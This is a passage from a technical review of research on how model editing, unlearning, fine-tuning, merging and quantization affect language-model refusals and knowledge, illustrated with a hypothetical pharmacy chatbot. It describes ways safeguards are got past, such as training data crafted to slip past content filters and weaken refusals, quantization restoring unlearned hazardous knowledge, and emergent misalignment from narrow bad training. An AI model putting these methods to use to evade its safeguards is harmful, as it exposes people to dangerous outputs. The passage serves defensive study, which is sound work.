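| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% |

These were a small fraction of the edits tested, so earlier studies that reported averages could easily have missed them. The usual locality test missed them too. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, but the model still passed the locality test. Another edit failed the locality test but left perplexity unchanged.

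On the two older models, most of the harmful edits had a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the cause to a mistake in the published code. In two places where ROME's formula has the averaged key *k*<sub>\*</sub>, the code instead used *k*<sub>o</sub>, the key from the prompt with nothing before it:

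$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_o}$$

If the two keys are similar, this hardly matters. If they barely overlap, the divisor is close to zero and the edit can become enormous. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, let *k*<sub>o</sub> be (0.1, −1). The divisor is then 0.1 instead of 1, and the edited matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\20&1\end{pmatrix}$$

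This matrix sends *k*<sub>o</sub> to (0, 1) as intended, so the model could pass a test that uses the bare prompt. But it sends the related key (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 16.6), whereas the correct formula would have given (0, 1.4).

Gupta and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, and the sudden collapses stopped. However, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that a similar correction prevented collapse on the edits that had caused it but mostly failed to install the new fact, because the edit was tied to the averaged key, which the bare prompt doesn't produce. When the tests put random text before the prompt, the models completed the edited statement correctly every time, but paraphrases succeeded in only 16.9% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 32.9% on GPT-J.

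### Damage that builds up

A deployed model would need many corrections, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in sequence to Llama 2 7B, leaving out those known to cause collapse. ROME barely changed the model's perplexity, but a form of fine-tuning raised it to about 2,200 and MEND raised it to about 45,000, so the mistake in ROME's code cannot explain every collapse.

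In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how general ability declines as edits accumulate. They applied edits from CounterFact one after another and tested the models on knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. PMET is a method related to MEMIT. These are the scores of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
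|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | not reported | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |

A score of zero is worse than guessing and means the model no longer produced usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models replied to any question with either nothing or random characters.

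PMET reduced every score to zero within 20 edits on Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, although it looks safe in this table. The table's figures for MEND are hard to reconcile with the perplexity of 45,000 that Yang and colleagues measured on the same model after only 107 edits. One possible explanation is that the edits had little effect in the later study, which tested general abilities but not whether the model had learned the new facts.

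Li, Liu and colleagues also conclude that larger models suffer less, but their results are mixed. After ten ROME edits, the 12-billion-weight Pythia model scored 2.6% on MMLU, while the 1-billion-weight version still scored 25.5%. The smaller model had lost nearly all its ability on another test, though, so neither model's size seems to have protected it.

The corrected ROME code did much better, at least on GPT-J. After 5,000 edits in sequence, Gupta and colleagues measured these scores:

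| GPT-J after 5,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected code | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

They acknowledge that general performance still declines at this scale, only more gradually.

### Why the published success rates are too high

These scores compare the probabilities of two answers and do not show what the model would write. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much such tests overstate the methods' success. They collected 19,249 questions from three established question-answering sets and edited models to correct the answers they got wrong. Under earlier test procedures, the success rate would have been about 96%. When Llama 2 7B had to answer the questions normally, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%.

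One reason is a practice called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the test software gives the model the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts every token of the answer in one pass. Suppose the correct answer is "200 mg of ibuprofen" and the edited chatbot would begin with "500". In normal use, it would continue from its own mistake. Under teacher forcing, it continues from "200" instead, so it may get all the remaining tokens right.

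The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides errors the model would have made after that point. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, an edited model began with the expected "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". For Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, Yang and colleagues found that 78.3% of answers were right when they cut them to length, and 55.6% when they let the model finish. Earlier tests also gave credit for partly correct answers and used the same wording for the edit and the test.

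The methods that did best under the old tests sometimes did worst under the new ones. GRACE, a memory-based method that stores corrections outside the model's weights, scored 98.3% on Llama 2 7B under the old procedure and 1.2% under the new one. Its corrections rarely appeared in the model's answers when tested the new way.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in sequence on three models, and the average success rate fell to about 10%. The corrected version of ROME scored only 0.1% on each model. It also scored only 3.4% to 11.4% on the old tests, so stricter marking doesn't fully explain the low scores. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with good results. The two studies used different models and facts, so success with one combination is weak evidence of success with another.

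Yang and colleagues also found that earlier corrections can fail after later edits. They made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in five batches of 20. The first batch initially worked well, but its success rate dropped sharply as they added more batches. The pharmacy would therefore have to retest its Tarvanol correction after every later edit.

The study didn't include AlphaEdit, which clearly outperformed ROME and MEMIT on Llama 3 in its developers' tests. Those tests also compared probabilities, so given the incoherent text Suresh and Hariharan saw, there is still little evidence that AlphaEdit would correct a chatbot's actual answers over a long series of edits.

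### Safety behaviour that weakens

An edit may also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* with a single ROME edit to Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developer had trained to refuse such requests. The edit inserted an accurate but harmful answer to one question. The researchers then asked the model other harmful questions, on the same topic and on different ones, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was unethical.

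| Topic of the edit | Unethical answers on the same topic, before → after | On other topics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 24.6% → 53.4% | 35.4% → 38.1% |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1% → 66.0% | 30.4% → 34.5% |
| Technology for weapons | 35.3% → 74.3% | 26.4% → 28.5% |
| Health and medicine | 10.8% → 8.8% | 31.8% → 28.4% |

In the first three rows, the share of unethical answers roughly doubled on the edited topic but rose only slightly elsewhere. General ability hardly changed. After an edit drawn from another set of harmful questions, the model scored 46.82% on MMLU, against 46.86% before. A developer who checked only for a loss of quality would have missed the rise in unethical answers.

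The result generalizes only weakly to Mistral 7B, where the average share of unethical answers rose from 30.0% to 32.8%. The measurements are also noisy. The study reports the unedited Llama model's rate for the same hate speech topic as 24.6% in one part and 18.0% in another.

Hazra and colleagues tested only edits that taught the model to answer a harmful question. They found that one such edit can weaken the model's refusals around the edit's topic, which matters to anyone who accepts a modified model from a stranger. Because they did not test harmless edits for comparison, the study does not show whether an honest correction, such as fixing a drug ingredient, would do the same.

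Li, Liu and colleagues used ordinary factual edits and concluded that a few dozen of them compromise safety, but their evidence is thin. After 20 ROME edits to Llama 2 7B Chat, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 30.2% to 29.1%. The score on ToxiGen, which tests whether the model recognises hate speech, fell from 51.8% to 48.7%, but both figures are close to the 50% or so that guessing would give. After 100 edits, when the model could no longer answer ordinary questions, both scores had recovered almost completely. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

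The better evidence on honest edits comes from Suresh and Hariharan, who saw correct refusals drop after thousands of AlphaEdit edits. No good measurement shows whether a handful of corrections to a current commercial model affects its refusals. A careful developer would test refusals after any edit, especially on related topics.

### Unlearning as a safety measure

A model trained on scientific papers may have learned information that would help someone make a biological weapon. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, whereas unlearning aims to change the model so that it no longer shows the knowledge at all.

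*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test and a method. The test (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They cover knowledge related to or leading up to dangerous work, because publishing questions on the most dangerous details would be risky. A low score is therefore indirect evidence that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

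The method is called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It changes the vectors inside the model, and needs two collections of text: one on the hazardous subject and one of ordinary writing. Training adjusts the weights of a few layers to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert h(x_{\text{f}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{r}}) - h_0(x_{\text{r}})\rVert^2$$

averaged over the tokens of both collections.

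- *h*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) is the vector that a chosen layer produces for a token of hazardous text.
- *u* is a random direction, fixed at the start, and *c* sets how far to push along it.
- *h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>) are the vectors for ordinary text in the changed model and in the original.
- *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving the original behaviour.

The first term pushes the vectors for hazardous text towards a meaningless direction, so the later layers get no useful information from them. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. As with AlphaEdit, this protects only the kind of text in the sample.

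On Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, RMU worked well by these measures:

| Zephyr 7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so most of the measured knowledge was gone. General ability fell by one point on average, but the losses were larger in neighbouring subjects such as virology, which a doctor or a student might have good reason to ask about.

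### Deleted or only suppressed

A low score can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer expresses it. The difference may not matter much if only ordinary customers use the model through a website, but it matters a great deal once someone can train the model further or download the weights.

One way to tell whether knowledge was removed or only hidden is to see how easily it comes back. A model that never learned a set of facts has to be taught each of them. If a little training on something else restores them, they must still have been in the weights.

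By this standard, most unlearning is suppression. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had been made to unlearn, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities in models treated with RMU. Someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model for another purpose could therefore undo the unlearning accidentally.

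Quantization can also undo unlearning, without any training, because it rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the hosting company then rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods make small changes to try to preserve the rest of the model, and small changes are the most likely to be lost in rounding.

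Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight. The main tests used knowledge from news articles and books, so the numbers may not carry over to RMU or to knowledge about weapons. They are still a good reason for a developer to test the quantized version that people will run.

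### Leaving the knowledge out of training

An alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

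Filtering training data also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A filter can remove only what its designers recognise as dangerous when they prepare the data. Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a model already in use, so the developer would have to train a replacement from scratch. Until then, the developer can combine unlearning with filters and access limits on the current model, but should not tell users or regulators that the knowledge has been deleted.

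## How further training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, even by accident, much as it can undo unlearning. Suppose the pharmacy wants its chatbot to write in the company's style and fine-tunes it on 1,000 old customer conversations. The conversations contain nothing dangerous, and the chatbot learns the style. But it may also start answering questions it used to refuse, such as how to misuse a prescription drug.

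### What one training step changes

A training example consists of a prompt and a target answer. The training software measures how improbable the model finds that answer, a quantity known as the loss, *L*. It then computes the gradient, ∇*L*, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves every weight slightly the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

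Here *θ* stands for all the weights, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to refusals, but many of the same weights help to produce them. Let *S* be a score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse a harmful request. For a small step,

$$S(\theta') - S(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step weakens refusals. In a toy model with two weights, where refusals depend only on the first, ∇*S* could be (1, 0). If a customer conversation gives ∇*L* = (0.5, 2), the dot product is 0.5, and a step with *η* = 0.1 lowers the refusal score by 0.05. Unlike ROME and AlphaEdit, ordinary fine-tuning has no term that protects other knowledge, and it may repeat the step thousands of times.

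### How much safety is lost

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) was the first widely cited demonstration that further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Training on a few harmful examples was enough to break a model's refusals, and training on ordinary instruction data weakened them too.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how further training affects safeguards in newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and counted how many harmful requests the model then answered. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, a common method that trains only an adapter.

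| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training on the 100 examples took only 25 weight updates. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. A copy trained on about 10,000 more refusals answered no harmful requests at first, but answered 59.6% of them after training on the same 100 examples.

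Guo and colleagues stress that general ability suffers much less than safety. Still, a loss of almost 14 points on MMLU is large, and a score of 28% is close to guessing, so a pharmacy that trained all the weights this way would probably notice the problem. The last row is more worrying because the model lost only about three points on MMLU but answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The result also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% under the same LoRA training.

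Other studies found that ordinary data sometimes does no measurable harm. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, had a language model rate answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. After LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10, but the smaller Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63. A developer therefore can't tell whether refusals will survive just from knowing that the training data is harmless.

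### Safety in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues proposed this in a later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model usually refuses after starting with "I'm sorry" and helps after starting with "Sure". Fine-tuning on helpful answers, none of which opens with an apology, may change how the model begins its answers and therefore whether it refuses.

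Guo and colleagues found some support for this. When they made fine-tuned models begin every answer with a fixed apology, the share of harmful requests the models answered fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Adding the apology didn't change the weights, so the models must still have contained much of what they needed to refuse.

Their explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They measured sharpness, which is how much the probability of a refusal changes when the weights shift slightly in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning, sharpness in one matrix of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

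In another test, the researchers took the vector that the safe model's final layer produced at the start of an answer and inserted it into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But after the final layer, the model only converts the vector into scores for the next token, so the swap would restore almost any lost behaviour, wherever in the model the damage lay. The recovery experiments are better evidence that the model could still recognise harmful requests. After training on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of answered harmful requests back to 0%, and a model that had lost the ability to recognise such requests would probably need more.

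However, the first words of a response cannot be the whole explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Kazdan and colleagues that gets past defences protecting only the opening by teaching a model to refuse at first and then comply.

### Overlap with harmful training

Another explanation is that ordinary training moves the weights partly in the same direction as harmful training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, constructed a "danger direction" by fine-tuning a copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracting the original weights. They built a safety direction from training on preferences for safe answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on ordinary data and measured how far it had moved along each direction, *V*, after *t* steps:

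$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

On three models and two datasets, movement along the danger direction grew steadily during training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or turned slightly negative. For Qwen3 8B, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 as movement along the danger direction rose from 0 to 6. That movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. A safety test early in training could therefore give good results shortly before refusals drop sharply.

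The comparison is harder to interpret because the two reference directions came from different training methods. The danger direction and the ordinary fine-tuning both came from imitating written answers, so some of their overlap may only reflect that shared method. Consistent with this, Wang, Hu and colleagues found a moderate similarity (0.29, where 1 means the same direction) between ordinary training and one kind of harmful training, although ordinary data barely affected refusals in their tests.

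Guo and colleagues tested the overlap explanation more directly. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. After training on these, Llama answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second selection method reduced the damage less, and increased it in one version of the model. Overlap at the start of training seems to affect how much the safeguards weaken, but they still weaken when it is avoided.

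### Curvature, and the claim that the loss is inevitable

Training can also start in a harmless direction and turn. Suppose refusals depend on a weight *a*, the new skill depends on a weight *b*, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2 + c\,a\,b$$

Training starts at *a* = *b* = 0, where the gradient is (0, −1), so the first step changes only *b*. Once *b* has grown, the gradient for *a*, which is *cb*, is no longer zero. With *c* = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move as follows:

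| Step | *a* (refusals) | *b* (new skill) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.005 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.0145 | 0.271 |

For a short training time *t*, *a* is roughly −*ct*²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to *a*², it grows as *t*⁴, so there would be little damage at first and then what looks like a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this and call the resulting loss of safety "structurally inevitable". Their proof requires three conditions:

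- Safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions of the weights.
- The first fine-tuning gradient almost misses those directions, with a component of at most *ε*.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them with a strength of at least *γ*.

The distance moved in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, is then at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

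where the last term stands for errors that are negligible while *t* is small.

The result depends mostly on the third condition, which assumes the turn that causes the damage. In the toy example, this means assuming that *c* isn't zero, since *a* never moves if it is. Springer and colleagues checked the first condition and found that safety was indeed concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the turning strength *γ*, because calculating it takes too much compute for large models.

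The proof also treats training as a smooth path and covers only an initial period of unspecified length. Unless *ε* is zero, the bound is uninformative until *t* exceeds about 2*ε*/*γ*, and by then the initial period may be over. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the original model already behaves ideally, although the paper says weaker assumptions would suffice. The "loss" in the theorem is a statistical distance from the original model's answers, so it can increase without the model complying with any harmful request.

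The experiments fit this narrower reading. LoRA training on mathematics or on summaries of conversations left Llama 3.2 3B no more harmful than before, so fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards. The theory still gives a reason to check the direction of training more than once, because a defence that blocks the sensitive directions at the start may fail later unless it keeps updating which directions it blocks.

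### Harmless examples that the model first refuses

Wang, Hu and colleagues identified an especially risky kind of harmless training data, which pairs harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with helpful answers. These examples teach the model to comply where it would have refused. The researchers tested whether this effect extends to harmful requests.

In the first experiment, they added words associated with danger to harmless instructions and kept the harmless answers. Each row comes from a single training run of Llama 3.1 8B:

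| Added words | Training prompts refused beforehand | Harmful requests without a refusal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random place | 33% | 11% |
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, at random places | 91% | 69% |

When the words always came at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore the ending and keep its other refusals. It had no such cue when the words were scattered. The training greatly weakened other refusals only when the model initially refused many of the examples and had no simple way to tell them apart from other requests.

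For the main experiment, the researchers rewrote whole instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them. An automatic content filter flagged none of the resulting examples. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after the rewritten data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. The model still answered ordinary questions about as readily as before.

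They also rewrote the same 100 instructions at four strengths. As the share of instructions the model initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, the model's harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

These researchers designed their data to weaken refusals, but data meant to fix a real fault can have the same form. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses harmless questions about doses, the obvious fix is to train it on those questions paired with good answers. The pharmacy should then check that the chatbot still refuses harmful requests, particularly about medicines.

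### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals does harm when someone asks it to. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, which can also affect people who ask innocent questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

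For the pharmacy, the equivalent danger would be a set of old conversations in which staff often gave careless medical advice. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on bad medical or financial advice and then sent them harmful requests on other subjects. The scores again run from 1 to 5:

| Training data, all weights trained | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
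| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on bad advice did nearly as much damage as training on openly harmful answers, and clearly more than training on ordinary data. But the test used only harmful requests, so it measured refusals, not the full range of behaviour that Betley and colleagues reported. The pharmacy would also need to ask the retrained chatbot ordinary questions and read the answers.

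Researchers disagree about the cause. One group traced the effect to internal features that correspond to personas, so training on bad advice in one field strengthens a generally harmful persona. Giordani (2025) argues that further training erodes earlier safety training. Springer and colleagues tried to predict the damage from how much each weight change overlaps with the directions that matter for safety. The prediction mostly worked when they trained all the weights, but it did not predict the damage from a harmful selection of Alpaca examples and did not clearly work for LoRA.

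Turner and colleagues (2025) observed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that models could remain stable for several training steps and then fail quickly. A single check halfway through training would therefore be poor protection.

### Merging models

Developers can also combine skills without more training, by merging models that share the same original weights. Suppose one fine-tuned copy writes in the pharmacy's style and another, downloaded from a stranger, speaks good Spanish. Let Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> be their differences from the original weights, *θ*<sub>0</sub>. The simplest merge is

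$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_1\Delta_1 + \lambda_2\Delta_2$$

where *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set how much of each change to keep. Setting both to one half averages the two models. The formula doesn't separate a useful skill from a fault, so if Δ<sub>2</sub> also weakened refusals, the merged model receives part of that change too.

The steering experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of addition can affect safety. Adding more of the danger direction to a model's weights made the model steadily less safe, and adding the safety direction made it steadily safer. But the danger direction came from harmful training, so the result doesn't show how much damage merging two useful models would do.

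Merging could produce an unsafe model from two copies that pass their tests. Suppose each copy has moved 4 units along the danger direction, and refusals fail beyond 6, roughly where the score of Qwen3 8B began to collapse. Averaging the copies leaves the merged model at 4, but adding both changes in full takes it to 8. The developer has to test the merged model because the tests of the two copies don't cover it.

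### Screening the training examples

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can remove risky examples before training. A content filter catches openly harmful text but can miss harmful data that looks harmless. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each example would weaken refusals. Its score is essentially the dot product ∇*L*·∇*S* from the training step above, where *S* is the model's preference for starting its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help", over "Sure".

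They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to summarise conversations, using 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 of two risky kinds. The first contained openly harmful answers. The second changed the model's described identity and contained little that a filter would recognise. The figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Identity examples |
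|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard, another filter | 7% | 53% |
| Added safety examples | 93% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA, which adjusts the weight changes | 99% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

The summaries were about equally good with every method. On other tasks, GradShield lowered scores by at most three points compared with no defence, and it raised the score on mathematics. Scoring the training data takes about as long as one pass through it, which Hu, Huang and colleagues put at 25% extra for a typical run of four passes. The procedure first trains the model on all the data, then trains it again on the filtered data if it fails the safety test. Training on a risky dataset therefore takes a little over twice as long as normal.

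GradShield worked less well when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful examples, 95% of harmful requests still succeeded after one round of filtering and 25% after two. The method also depends on a reliable safety test and does not cover attacks that hide behind a secret trigger or code. Filtering may not be enough when a developer trains all the weights, since Guo and colleagues saw large losses even from the examples with the least harmful gradients.

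Wang, Zhang and colleagues rank every example by whether it would move the weights more towards their danger direction or their safety direction. After training on 1,000 high-risk examples from Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 79.8% of harmful requests, compared with 4.7% after training on 1,000 low-risk examples. Rankings from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model also worked for one with 32 billion, so a developer could score examples with a smaller model. In two of the twelve main comparisons, some of the groups between the extremes were ranked in the wrong order. The ranking also became much less reliable when the calculation started from weights that reacted little to the danger direction.

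### Limiting how far the model can move

LoRA itself limits the weight changes, and in tests by Guo and colleagues it preserved both refusals and general knowledge much better than training all the weights. Its protection weakened with more data, as the rise from 2.4% to 44.8% shows. They also tried ASAM, a training method that looks for solutions less sensitive to small weight changes. It helped less than LoRA, with 63.3% of harmful requests succeeding after 100 examples.

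Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the limit during training. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where *L*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original. A separate risk predictor raises *β* when a batch of examples looks dangerous, so the model learns less from it, and lowers *β* for ordinary work.

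After training on harmful data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.9% of harmful requests without a defence, 4.3% with a fixed constraint and 3.7% with the adjustable one. The difference between the two constraints was larger on Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 13.7% with the fixed constraint and 5.7% with the adjustable one. Goel and colleagues report that task performance remained competitive and conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict. But the method depends on the risk predictor, which might give a low score to harmless-looking examples like those of Wang, Hu and colleagues. Training would then proceed with little constraint.

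### Adding safety examples

Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data is the simplest defence, and its results vary the most. In the GradShield comparison, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 75% to 8% with the identity examples, but only from 98% to 93% with openly harmful examples. Adding ordinary data is even less reliable. Wang, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 of their rewritten examples with up to 2,000 ordinary ones, and the model still failed to refuse at least 79% of harmful requests in all but one mixture.

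Safety examples can also repair a model afterwards. After training on 5,000 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to bring the rate of answered harmful requests back to 0%. General ability mostly held up, but in one case the score on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, fell by 10.6 points. A model can reach 0% by refusing too much, so the pharmacy should check that the repaired chatbot still answers ordinary questions about medicines.

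## Faults introduced by compression, prompts and serving software

A service can start behaving differently even though nobody has retrained its model. The company hosting a pharmacy's chatbot might compress the model's weights to save memory, an engineer might shorten the system prompt, or a software update might change how the servers pick each token. A developer that repeats its safety tests only after further training would miss all these changes.

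### How quantization changes a calculation

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization often cuts this to 4, so a weight can take only 16 values. One common method divides the weights into groups of 64, places 16 evenly spaced values from the smallest to the largest weight in each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of these values. The software also stores the spacing and starting point for each group, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights then needs about 4 gigabytes instead of 14.

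Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. The spacing is 0.75/15 = 0.05, and four of the weights change as follows:

| Original weight | Stored as | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the model multiplies these weights by the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and adds the results, it gets 0.55 both before and after rounding, because the errors cancel. With the inputs (1, −2, 2, 1), it gets 0.47 before and 0.55 after. If this number were the score for opening an answer with "Sorry", and "Sure" had a score of 0.50, the rounded model would refuse a request that the original was more likely to answer than refuse. Errors with the opposite signs would have lowered the score to 0.39 and made a refusal less likely. The effect of rounding therefore depends on both the size of the errors and how they line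 up with the input.

### Effects on refusals

Quantization can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and it can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed versions of the same models, which had up to about 7 billion weights each. The table counts the versions whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while their text quality improved or fell by no more than about two points. The formats beginning with Q are for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and the digit roughly indicates the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

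| Format | Versions tested | Refusals fell but quality held |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 16 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S and Q2_K | 12 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 |

The largest loss was in Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points after GPTQ compression while its text-quality score rose by more than eight. An AI judge that read the answers separately put the largest change in any GPTQ version at 51 points, so the exact size is uncertain. A change of either size would be a serious failure that a quality check would have missed.

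Other audits found smaller or opposite effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kharinaev and colleagues in which no method was consistently safest across 66 quantized versions. It also cites work by Prasad and Pal in which some models refused more after quantization.

Kaya's own study tested three small models in two ways. In one test, the software forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the other, the model chose its own opening in reply to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The figures are changes in percentage points after 4-bit quantization, as labelled by an AI judge:

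| Model | Compliance with jailbreaks | Harmful answers after a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
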